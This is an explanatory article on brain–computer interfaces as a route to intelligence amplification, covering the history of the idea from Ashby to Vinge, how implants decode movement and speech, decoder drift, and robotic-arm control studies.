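# Intelligence amplification through brain–computer interfaces, and whether it could lead to superintelligence

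## What is intelligence amplification, and why might it lead to superintelligence?

Intelligence amplification means using technology to raise a person's effective ability to solve problems, whereas artificial intelligence usually means building a machine that does the thinking alone. Broadly defined, intelligence amplification includes pencil and paper, slide rules and search engines. Its most literal form is the brain–computer interface (BCI), which records brain activity and turns it into commands, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both.

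People who have lost the use of their limbs or voice already use experimental BCIs to move robotic arms, type and speak. Some writers thought that a person and a computer, coupled closely enough, would together think better than any human ever has. A few thought this might lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every domain. The main statements of the idea date from 1956 to 1993, before any paralysed person had controlled a computer through a brain implant.

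### Neurons, spikes and bits

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. A neuron signals by sending a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long, down a fibre to its junctions with other neurons (synapses). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated how much computing power would match all this activity. He put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, and assumed that a synapse carries around 100 signals a second. He treated the resulting total as a ceiling, since large groups of neurons often fire together and so repeat one another. Even if the true figure is a thousand times lower, which he thought possible, an electrode beside a handful of neurons picks up very few of the brain's signals.

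A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because each bit halves the number of options left, and choosing one of N takes log₂ N bits. The information rate of an interface is the number of bits per second that its user conveys through it, after allowing for errors.

BCIs can carry information out of the brain or into it. A recording interface picks up neural activity, and an algorithm called a decoder estimates from it what the person is trying to do. A stimulating interface uses a small current to make nearby neurons fire. This can, for instance, give the user of a robotic hand some sense of touch.

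They also differ in where the hardware sits. The most common non-invasive method, electroencephalography (EEG), uses electrodes on the scalp. It requires no surgery, but the skull and skin blur the signal, and each electrode registers the summed activity of a very large number of neurons. An intracortical array is a set of tiny electrodes that a surgeon pushes into the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where each electrode can pick up spikes from the few neurons closest to it. Some implants lie on the surface of the brain, which gives a coarser signal but avoids piercing the tissue. Stimulation has the same trade-off between precision and invasiveness. A magnetic coil held against the head can excite neurons without surgery, but only a whole patch of them at once.

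Nearly all clinical work on BCIs aims at restoration, which means returning a function that somebody has lost. A man who cannot speak and gets back a slow, error-prone voice has gained a great deal, but he still speaks less well than he did before his illness. Superintelligence would require very large enhancement, which means giving a person abilities beyond those they had when healthy.

### What would count as superintelligence

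Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He left the material open: a digital computer would qualify, and so would networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community would not. They manage tasks that no individual could, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at plenty of things. (His example is that you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

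In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he separated three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises chapter by page:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on tasks that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

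Bostrom thought that any one of these forms could eventually produce the others. To qualify as a collective superintelligence, a group of minds would have to far outperform every existing thinking system across many general domains. Because no company does this, the collective form is consistent with his earlier exclusion of companies.

For a person joined to a computer, speed is the least promising of the three forms. According to Bostrom's comparison in the same guide, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. But if the person has to follow and approve each step, the pair moves at the person's pace. The pair can go faster if the computer runs ahead unsupervised, but then most of the thinking is ordinary machine thinking. Many people linked to one another and to computers would be a candidate for the collective form.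 BCI enthusiasts usually have in mind something closer to the quality form, a person who can hold in mind or understand problems that used to be out of reach.

The definition is also too broad, because it counts any pair that includes an already superintelligent computer, even if the human contributes nothing. Amplification is a route to superintelligence only if the person adds something that the computer lacks, so that the pair becomes superintelligent when the computer alone would not, or does so sooner.

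### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase comes from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, began from the observation that human intelligence has a ceiling. Tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He suggested that the Romans faced the same situation with muscle, and that the right answer was the steam engine rather than breeding stronger slaves. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower and has a thousand at his disposal, and an intelligence-amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That IQ figure doesn't mean much, because IQ scores rank people relative to one another, but Ashby used only the analogy with power.

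Ashby defined intelligence as the power of appropriate selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. He calculated that the random left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell out any given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Unlike the air, a mathematician can pick out that equation and discard everything else.

Ashby took seriously the objection that a machine can never do better than its maker, because it can only select what its maker built it to select. He replied that selection can happen in two stages, and that the second can be much bigger than the first. Suppose you need a plumber and know of two, Brown and Green. You choose Green, which is a one-bit selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Your one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit selection,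 and you get the same number as if you had searched the directory yourself.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that a machine can amplify its owner's power of selection, but that the extra selection has to come from somewhere else. One of his examples is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, up or down, a hundred times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit decisions over a year. If the owner can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of design choices, the thermostat then makes all 36,500 decisions, an amplification of about 36 times. In a similar example, about mechanics who maintain air-conditioners, Ashby traced the extra selection to the people who designed and made the machines and to the rooms themselves, whose temperature the machines measure directly. The total selection also can't exceed the sum of its parts. A two-bit selection followed by a three-bit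 one can't pick out a single playing card from 52, because that takes 5.7 bits. Similarly, a crane designer is right that there is no real amplification, but a docker who has to move a locomotive can still reasonably think of the crane as an amplifier.

Counted this way, intelligence may gain little from a faster link between brain and machine through electrodes. In the plumber case, a single bit passed from employer to secretary, and a faster channel between them would have gained nothing. In Ashby's most extreme example, singling out one atom in the visible universe, about one in 10⁷³, takes just over four minutes at one yes-or-no question per second, provided that every question halves the remaining possibilities. If the machine can choose such questions, one bit per second from the person is enough. A faster link helps only when the person has a lot to convey that the machine can neither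 work out nor ask for, or when the machine has a lot to convey that the person can't take in by eye and ear.

The user of Ashby's machine would only have to state the conditions wanted (his example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year). The machine would then try random variations until it found a stable arrangement that met them. Ashby knew that blind search could take longer than the age of the universe. His main reason for hope was that many problems can be solved in parts. With a thousand components and a hundred possible values for each, testing every combination is hopeless at any speed, but if each component can be settled separately, there are only 100,000 tests to run, which takes a little over a day at one per second. Most people today would call such a machine artificial intelligence, since the human does nothing after setting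 the goal. The current sense of "intelligence amplification", in which the human still does part of the thinking, came a few years later.

### Symbiosis, and the human as part of the system

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted between people and computers to that between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva feeds in the tree's ovary and the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, so they depend on each other and thrive together. Licklider hoped that within a few years people and computers would be coupled so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

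In Licklider's symbiosis, each partner does the part of the thinking that it does best. He excluded what J. D. North had called the "mechanically extended man", in which a person supplies the initiative, direction and judgement and the machine only extends the person's reach or eyesight, because that involves only one organism. He also excluded the opposite case, which he saw in the large military information systems of his day. Their engineers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever the machinery couldn't.

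In Licklider's 1960 account of human–computer symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle very unlikely events. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. (Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that clerical work took up most of them.) The computer could also attempt diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role. This division of labour reflected the machines he had, and symbiosis does not require it to stay the same.

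Licklider wanted people and computers to work together in real time, which the usual way of using computers in 1960 didn't allow. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, waits a week for 47 seconds of computing, and gets back twenty feet of printout suggesting a tactic that needs further simulation, by which time the battle is over. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" but noted that their nervous systems have very many channels active in parallel. He thought displays and controls were the least advanced part of the enterprise, since most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. To achieve "very close coupling" between person and computer, he proposed shared computers, better memory, better programming languages, a screen that both could draw on, and speech recognition, none of which required a connection to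 the brain.

Licklider also thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain in most of its functions, a point that people who cite him tend to leave out. He was content to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and proposed symbiosis for the interval before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do significant military thinking unaided by 1980, which by his reckoning left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. On this view, intelligence amplification is useful only until a human partner adds nothing to what the machine can do alone.

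Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked what exactly becomes more intelligent, a question Licklider had passed over. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, through four means: artifacts, language, methods and training. A person from a culture without cars has the same brain as a commuter but cannot drive through traffic, because they lack all four. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to Ashby, because it seemed to imply making people cleverer. He accepted it once he had decided that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of trained human and tools, while the person's native intelligence is unchanged.

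His best illustration is an imaginary writing machine, which he described years before word processors existed. It lets a writer sweep a stylus over old drafts and copy any passage into a new one. Besides saving typing, this changes how the writer works. A writer who can rearrange a draft easily will put thoughts down in any order and sort them out afterwards, and will therefore attempt more complicated arguments. The writer may also start to keep files that would have been too much trouble before. A change in a basic skill thus changes the more complex skills that depend on it. By the same reasoning, a better tool may help people little until their methods and training change too, so a trial that gives them a new interface for an afternoon could miss most of the gain.

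Engelbart also provided the idea behind the case for BCIs. He wrote that people affect the world only by what they can transmit through "limited motor channels", using what they take in through limited senses. He recommended computer screens and keyboards as the first improvement, and using each gain in effectiveness to help pursue the next.

### Vinge's shortcut

None of these three predicted superintelligence from coupling people to computers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did so at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

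- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He expected one of these to succeed between 2005 and 2030, and thought progress would then speed up sharply because something smarter than a human would be driving it.

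Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces under intelligence amplification, and argued that it was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in people, so building on a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one from scratch. He did not want AI research cut, because results in either field would help the other. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but had largely given up that hope by the end of the essay.

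Vinge's remarks on brain links later in the same essay weaken this appealing argument. He thought that a direct link of about 100 bits per second could be feasible without choosing the target neurons precisely, because the brain would learn to use whatever connection it got. A link like that does build on a problem already solved. For a wide link he looked to the optic nerve, which could potentially carry around a million bits per second, but he wrote that engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding the new connection on top of the brain's existing inputs would be much harder still. He proposed experiments on animal embryos, so that a brain could grow around the electrodes. Amplification therefore avoids the need to understand the brain only when the link is narrow, and a narrow link is the kind least likely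 to make anyone superhuman.

Vinge also remarked that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If so, a keyboard and a screen were already enough to raise a person's test score, though not to make that person superintelligent. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from a "strong" kind that differs from us as we differ from dogs. He suspected that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to one human insight. His two kinds match Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence fairly closely.

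### The argument in five premises

Nobody in this line of writers set the argument out whole. Assembled from what they did say, and put so that each step can fail separately, it runs:

1. Closer coupling between a person and a computer makes the pair more capable.
2. The link between them, meaning how fast and how accurately information crosses it, is what limits the pair now.
3. Engineers can widen that link greatly.
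4. Each gain in the pair's ability helps to produce the next gain (call this cumulative gain).
5. The process carries the pair past the best human minds by a wide margin, in almost every domain.

Licklider and Engelbart would both have agreed with the first claim. Engelbart's limited channels and Licklider's complaint about typewriters point towards the second, but both men thought that methods, languages and training mattered too, so the link was not the only limit. Vinge was most hesitant about the third. The last two are his, though Engelbart's research strategy was an early and much more modest version of the fourth. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have since argued for merging people with machines on other grounds, chiefly so that people can keep up with AI.

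The argument needs all five premises. A high-speed implant, for example, wouldn't help someone solve problems faster if their real difficulty was understanding what the computer had already put on the screen. The fifth premise also doesn't follow from the fourth. Each improvement might help with the next while the improvements themselves keep shrinking. The person and computer together would then level off, perhaps well above an unaided person but still far short of a superintelligence. Nobody can run the whole process in a laboratory, so the evidence on these two premises has to be indirect. It has to come from how past tools sped up the making of later ones and from which parts of the human–computer pair would stay at human speed.

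Experimenters can already test the first three premises. To find out whether coupling a person to a computer helps, and whether the link between them limits the pair's performance, they can vary only the connection and measure how well the pair solves problems. Much of this work needs no surgery, only healthy volunteers with keyboards, screens and microphones. To find out how far the link can widen, they can count the neurons that each generation of device reaches and measure the information rate its users achieve.

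## How does an implant turn neural activity into a command?

Someone with a broken neck may be unable to move a hand but can still try. Trying, which researchers call attempted movement, makes neurons fire in the motor cortex, the strip of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. Most implanted BCIs use electrodes there to record some of this activity. Software counts the neurons' electrical spikes, a decoder estimates the intended movement from the counts, and a computer moves a cursor or robotic arm to match. The user sees the result and adjusts.

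### What each kind of electrode picks up

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs, compare the main electrode designs, which differ roughly like this:

| Electrodes | Position | What they pick up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah array | Up to 96 silicon needles in the cortex | Spikes from the few neurons nearest each tip, plus slower voltage waves from the surrounding tissue |
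| Flexible threads (Neuralink's N1) | 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads in the cortex | The same |
| Surface grid (electrocorticography, or ECoG) | On the surface of the brain | The summed activity of many thousands of neurons per electrode |
| Stent electrodes (Synchron's Stentrode) | Inside a blood vessel near the cortex | A weaker and less localised sum |
| EEG cap | On the scalp | A blurred sum over a wide area, mixed with signals from the eyes and face muscles |

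A surface grid can't separate individual spikes, but the strength of the fast ripples it records, between 70 and 150 cycles a second, rises roughly in proportion to the firing rate of the neurons underneath. A grid also covers much more cortex than an array a few millimetres across, which helps with speech because the relevant neurons are spread out.

Many of the electrodes in an array record no spikes. Hahn and colleagues (2025) followed 14 Utah arrays in people for an average of 2.8 years and found spikes on only 35.6% of electrodes, or about 34 out of 96. That share fell by only 7% over the study, and the arrays lasted better than earlier work in monkeys suggested.

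### From voltage to spike counts

The implant samples the voltage at each intracortical electrode thousands of times a second. A filter removes the slow waves and keeps the fast part of the signal, where spikes show up as brief dips. Software then marks a spike each time the voltage crosses a set threshold. Paradromics' *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability*, an implant company's account of its recordings in sheep, describes the result as a row of tick marks for each channel.

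One electrode often picks up several neurons. Researchers can try to separate them by the shapes of their spikes, but many systems count every time the electrode's voltage crosses a set threshold, regardless of which neuron caused it. Pooling the signals this way loses some detail, though it may work better when individual neurons drop out of range.

The software then counts the spikes in short time bins, often 20 milliseconds long. One widely used set of speech recordings comes from 256 electrodes. For each electrode and bin, it stores the spike count and the power of the signal in the spike frequencies, which makes 512 numbers 50 times a second. Most of these numbers contain very little information on their own, because a neuron firing 27 times a second produces on average only about half a spike per bin, so the decoder has to combine many neurons and many bins.

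### Decoding a direction from four neurons

Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest when the person attempts to move in one particular direction (the neuron's preferred direction) and progressively more slowly as the attempt points further away from it. The usual approximation is cosine tuning:

firing rate = b + m · cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the direction of the attempted movement, θₚ is the preferred direction, b is the baseline rate, and m is the modulation, meaning how far the rate swings above and below the baseline.

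Suppose a decoder reads four neurons with preferred directions of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each has a baseline of 20 spikes a second and a modulation of 10. The user tries to move up and to the right, at 45°.

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second | Difference from baseline | Contribution (right, up) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (right) | 27 | +7 | (7, 0) |
| 90° (up) | 27 | +7 | (0, 7) |
| 180° (left) | 13 | −7 | (7, 0) |
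| 270° (down) | 13 | −7 | (0, 7) |

The decoder has to recover the 45° direction from the firing rates. For each neuron, it subtracts the baseline from the rate and draws an arrow whose length is the size of the difference. The arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction, or in the opposite direction if the difference is negative. The sum of the arrows is the population vector. Here it points 14 to the right and 14 up, which is 45°. The neurons that prefer left and down contribute as much as the other two, by firing below baseline.

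Real spike counts are much noisier than this. If spikes arrive at random around the average rate, four neurons recorded for a full second give a direction that is typically off by about 18°, and a tenth of a second of recording gives almost no usable information. With 400 such neurons, all independent, a tenth of a second is enough to get within about 6°. In practice, adding neurons helps less than this. Hahn and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of decoded movement rose only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added the same amount.

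The population vector also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread. If most of the neurons preferred rightward movement, the estimates would lean to the right. Most linear decoders therefore learn a weight for each channel from examples. During calibration, targets appear on a screen and the user tries to move towards them, which gives the software both the spike counts and the intended direction. The software then picks the weights that give the smallest squared error.

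### The Kalman filter

A decoder that starts afresh every 20 milliseconds produces a jittery cursor. People don't change their intended movement that abruptly, and a Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers also use to track aircraft, takes advantage of this. It rests on two equations:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + wₜ

xₜ = C zₜ + vₜ

In a cursor BCI, zₜ is the intended velocity at time step t, and xₜ is the list of spike counts, each measured from its baseline. In the first equation, the present velocity is the previous velocity multiplied by a matrix A, plus a random change wₜ. In the second, the spike counts are the present velocity multiplied by a matrix C, plus noise vₜ. Cosine tuning is a case of the second equation in which C contains each neuron's preferred direction and modulation.

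At every step, the filter uses the first equation to predict the velocity and the second to predict the spike counts that should go with it. It then compares these with the actual counts and uses the difference to correct the velocity. The correction is larger when the spikes are more reliable relative to the prediction. Suppose the prediction from the previous movement is 10 cm/s to the right, with a variance of 4, and the estimate from the new spikes alone is 16 cm/s, with a variance of 12. The filter moves 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, of the way from the first to the second, giving 11.5 cm/s. If extra neurons cut the second variance to 4, it would move halfway, to 13 cm/s. With a poor recording, the filter relies mostly on its prediction, so the cursor moves smoothly but is slow to respond when the user changes direction.

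Both equations are linear and assume bell-shaped noise, but neural activity may not fit these assumptions. Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues argue in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* that the constraints on neural activity may be quite different from those most decoders assume. They built a decoder called MINT around different constraints. Neural networks also avoid the linear assumption, but they need more data, and simple linear decoders remain competitive when only a few minutes of data are available.

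### The user's corrections

T5, a man in the BrainGate2 trial, had two Utah arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. To move the cursor, he attempted to move his hand as though it held a joystick, and a linear decoder turned the neural activity into cursor velocity. To select something, he either held the cursor over it or attempted a click, which a separate decoder detected. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 of his sessions in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. In recorded data, a linear decoder typically explained only about 39% of the variation in the intended movement, even when they fitted and tested it on data from the same session.

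An imprecise decoder can still steer a cursor because the user can see errors and correct them. Results from recorded data are therefore an imperfect guide to live control, where changing the feedback can also change the neural activity. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe users changing their strategy in response to the decoder's mistakes while the decoder adapts to the users, which can improve control or destabilise it.

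### Decoding speech

Speech is also a movement, and the most successful speech BCIs record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When the user tries to say a sentence, a neural network uses the spike features to estimate, for each short stretch of time, the probability of every phoneme (the roughly 40 distinct sounds of English) and of a "blank", meaning no new sound.

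When a user makes no intelligible sound, researchers can't tell when each phoneme began, so they can't label each time bin of the training data. The common solution, connectionist temporal classification, requires them to know only which sentence the user attempted. It adds up the probabilities of every timing that gives the right phoneme sequence. For the word "cat", both "k k – a – t" and "– k a a t t" count as correct (the dashes are blanks), because merging the repeats and dropping the blanks leaves k-a-t.

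The phoneme probabilities then go to a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is in ordinary English. The system multiplies how well a sentence fits the neural data by how likely it is as English, and looks for the sentence with the highest product. The sounds p and b use almost the same lip movement, so the neural data might favour "pat" over "bat" by only 5 to 4. If the sentence so far is "he hit the ball with a", the language model might rate "bat" a thousand times more likely. The product then favours "bat" by 800 to 1, which is almost certainly correct. But if the user meant "pat" and the neural data favoured it by 50 to 1, the system would still print "bat", because the product would favour "bat" by 20 to 1.

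In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested how much a network could decode without the external language model. They used the 256-electrode recordings mentioned above, in which a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, attempted 10,948 prompted sentences over about 20 months. Their network turned the activity directly into letters. On 1,426 sentences it had not trained on, its character error rate was 23.8%, against 30% for the standard network supplied with the data. It decoded some sentences perfectly. Others were wrong but readable, such as "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry." A few were unintelligible, with "Some new types of furniture" decoded as "Thon ne lases are pier."

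If those errors fell at random, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in bad sentences. Khanday and colleagues note that an earlier system with a language model had kept the same man's word error rate below 5%. The language model's contribution is clearly large, but comparing the two systems doesn't measure it exactly because they used different networks.

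The 23.8% also reflects more than the neural signal. The network trained on 8,072 English sentences and must have learned some English from them, since no tongue movement distinguishes the c in "country" from a k. Khanday and colleagues also chose the best version of their network using the same sentences they report results on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. However, a better network might extract more from the same recordings.

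The neural signal thus supplies an approximate sequence of sounds, often good enough for a reader to guess the sentence. The language model fills in much of the rest. It has to supply word boundaries, since all ten of the most common letter confusions involved a space. It also has to choose between "weather" and "whether", a choice that no recording of attempted speech could settle. In Ashby's terms, part of the selection comes from the text that trained the language model. This makes the user's speech more fluent without getting more information from the brain, but it can also replace the word the user intended with a likely one.

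### Why decoders stop working

In the same study, the error rate rose from around 10% in the early sessions to 40–45% in the later ones. Khanday and colleagues suspect that the electrodes had shifted, become surrounded by tissue and begun picking up different neurons. Wilson and colleagues add that single neurons change their behaviour and that electrodes wear out. In *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, the neurons recorded in six monkeys changed substantially over one to three months while the animals' movements stayed generally stable, so changes in what the user does can't be the whole explanation.

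This drift can spoil a decoder in two ways, and the four neurons above illustrate both. Suppose the baseline of the 0° neuron rises from 20 to 30 while the decoder still subtracts 20. The decoder now adds a constant 10 to the right. An attempt at 45° comes out at about 30°, and the cursor slides right even when the user is resting. Software can correct this by continually updating its estimate of each baseline.

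Suppose instead that the electrode moves slightly and picks up a neuron that prefers 180° in place of the 0° neuron. An attempt to move right then makes both 180° neurons fire less. The decoder still treats one of them as a 0° neuron, so their contributions cancel and the cursor stays put. The decoder needs new weights; updating the baselines won't help, because they haven't changed.

In T5's recordings, both problems grew quickly. After one to two weeks, the false push on the cursor was typically about 79% as strong as his full effort, which Wilson and colleagues consider enough to make control almost impossible. The weights of decoders fitted one to two weeks apart typically differed by an angle of 71°, compared with 41° for decoders fitted within the same session (at 90° they would have nothing in common). An old decoder explained 21% of the movement, down from 39%.

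The standard remedy is to recalibrate, often daily, and the user can't do anything else with the device during calibration. Wilson and colleagues found a way to recalibrate during ordinary use. If a cursor keeps moving towards the top left of the screen, even shakily, the user is probably aiming at something there. Their algorithm infers the most probable sequence of targets from the cursor's path, estimates how certain each one is, and retrains the decoder as though the user had been told to aim at those targets. T5 used it for a month without any standard recalibration.

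The main alternative is to realign each new day's neural activity with the old pattern and keep the old decoder. It did equally well between pairs of days, but its errors built up in simulations lasting two months. Neither approach could correct for a very long gap in one step, so recalibration has to keep up with the drift. Long-term use is still possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS has used a speech implant independently for two years.

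### Decoders pretrained on other recordings

Until recently, nearly every decoder was trained from scratch on a few minutes or hours of one person's data. Researchers are now trying the method that worked for language models, training one large network on all the data available and then adapting it. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) describes NDT3, a network trained on 2,000 hours of spikes, paired with movements and other behaviour, from more than 30 monkeys and humans. The team's poster, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, reports that six were human and that the network has 350 million parameters, about the size of the language model GPT-2.

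They then adapted NDT3 to eight new datasets, which ranged from the force of a person's grasp to arm and hand movement in seven dimensions. It decoded better than a network trained from scratch, and the advantage held with up to 90 minutes of data from the new setting. In reaching tasks, the advantage also persisted as the neurons' firing patterns changed over time. However, all four human datasets were open-loop, meaning the person wasn't controlling anything with the decoder, so they don't show how much NDT3 would improve live control.

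A bigger network seems unlikely to remove two of the obstacles that Ye and colleagues identified. The first is that sensors vary. Channel 12 in one brain has no counterpart in another, so what a network learns from one implant only partly applies to the next. The second is that the movements in the data are stereotyped, because laboratory subjects repeat the same few reaches. Every model Ye and colleagues tested did worse on continuous movement than on separate trials. More recent work reports further gains, mostly in animals. *RPNT* (2026), for example, describes a network, trained on monkey recordings, that matched or beat existing decoders on new sessions, animals and recording sites.

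NDT3 needed recordings labelled with known movements, and most of what an implant records in daily life has no such labels. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) combines training on labelled movements with training the network to fill in hidden stretches of spike data, which requires no movement labels. In recordings from monkeys and mice, the combination beat labelled training alone, especially when a new session had few labelled examples.

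Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced something similar in October 2026. Its trial participants had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours, but much of the data had gone unused because nobody had labelled it, according to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026). The company used this data to train encoders, networks that turn drifting spikes into more stable numbers for the decoder. It claims that some decoders now last for weeks instead of days, and that calibration for some users fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

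The encoders seem to be specific to each participant. Neuralink's announcement, quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), lists pooling data across participants as a future direction. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes one early test of transfer, in which Neuralink moved a model from its ninth participant to its second and kept 99% of the weights fixed. The company says the model beat the second participant's existing decoder. The test involved only one pair of people, and all of these results are the company's own. If they hold up, they mean less time spent on calibration, which matters a great deal to someone who uses the device every day.

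### Attempted movement is not thought in general

A decoder can only produce the kinds of output that its training examples covered. For most implants, those examples are attempted movements of the hand, arm or mouth. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) distinguishes attempted speech, where the person tries to articulate, from imagined speech. Imagined speech is harder to decode because the signals are often less distinct and less tightly timed, and there is no sound to check the result against.

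Brain scanners have come closest to reading ideas directly. Researchers have used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow across the whole brain, to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or reading. This method requires hours of recording from each person and relies heavily on a language model to produce the words, and blood flow changes too slowly for conversation. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* reports that Synchron's chief executive said the company's planned brain model will learn by "abstracting human cognition at its source". This is still an ambition, and Synchron's electrodes, which sit inside a blood vessel, pick up a coarser signal than an array in the cortex.

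A motor decoder therefore can't use the thoughts of someone working on a proof or trying to remember a name. The person first has to turn the thought into words or movements, as anyone with a keyboard does. The implant then bypasses the muscles, which is what a paralysed person needs. But Engelbart's "limited motor channels" begin before the muscles, in the motor cortex that these devices record from.

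## How well can people control a prosthetic arm, hand or leg with neural signals?

Prosthetic limbs are harder for a decoder to control than cursors. A cursor moves in two dimensions, but a robotic arm needs seven degrees of freedom, or independently controlled movements, to pick up a cup from any angle: three to position the hand, three to turn it and one to close it. A wrong movement can also knock the cup over.

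After a spinal injury or a brainstem stroke, commands no longer reach the arm, so electrodes for a prosthetic limb have to record from the brain. In an amputee, commands still travel down the nerves to the stump, where electrodes can pick them up, usually from muscle.

### From one degree of freedom to ten

One of the first people to try a robotic arm through an intracortical array was a 25-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. In 2006 he managed simple movements with one degree of freedom, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*.

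In *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia*, Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues (2012) tested a woman of 58 and a man of 65 who could neither speak nor use their limbs after brainstem strokes. Each had a single 96-electrode array in the motor cortex. A Kalman filter turned their neural activity into movement of a robotic hand in three dimensions, and a second decoder detected when they tried to squeeze. The targets were foam balls, six centimetres across, on flexible supports. The man grasped the ball in 62% of his attempts, all in one session. The woman grasped it in 21% of attempts with an arm she had used on and off for a year, and in 46% with the model the man used, which was new to her but had a hand that opened wider. A successful reach and grasp typically took about nine and a half seconds.

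The woman also used the arm to drink coffee from a bottle through a straw, succeeding in four of six attempts. She had not brought a drink to her own mouth since her stroke more than 14 years earlier. Hochberg and colleagues made the arm easier to control for this task by limiting her steering to the plane of the table and having each squeeze command trigger one of four prepared hand actions, depending on the stage she had reached.

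In *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia* (Collinger, Wodlinger and colleagues, 2013), a 52-year-old woman with two arrays controlled all seven degrees of freedom. After 13 weeks of training, she completed about 92% of the reaching tasks, which required matching a target's position, angle and grip. Chance would have given about 6%. She reached ten degrees of freedom in a 2015 study, described in the review *A Brain-Controlled Quadruped Robot*, which replaced the single open-and-close command with several commands for the shape of the hand. She performed well above chance on every test. Ten is still the highest number in any of the studies described here.

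### Adding touch

All of these users had to rely on sight. They could see the robotic hand reach an object but couldn't feel whether the fingers had closed on it, and the hand often hid the point of contact. People constantly use touch to adjust their grip. The review *Exploring the Use of Brain-Computer Interfaces in Stroke Neurorehabilitation* gives lighting a match and finding a key as examples of tasks that especially depend on touch.

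Stimulation can supply some of the missing touch. The somatosensory cortex, a strip just behind the motor cortex, receives signals from the skin and is laid out as a rough map of the body. If a small current excites the neurons that normally respond to the index finger, the person feels something on that finger. Sensors in the robotic hand measure the force on each finger, and a computer converts the measurements into pulses of current at the matching electrodes. Similarly, stimulating a nerve that used to serve an amputee's hand produces sensations that feel as if they come from the missing hand.

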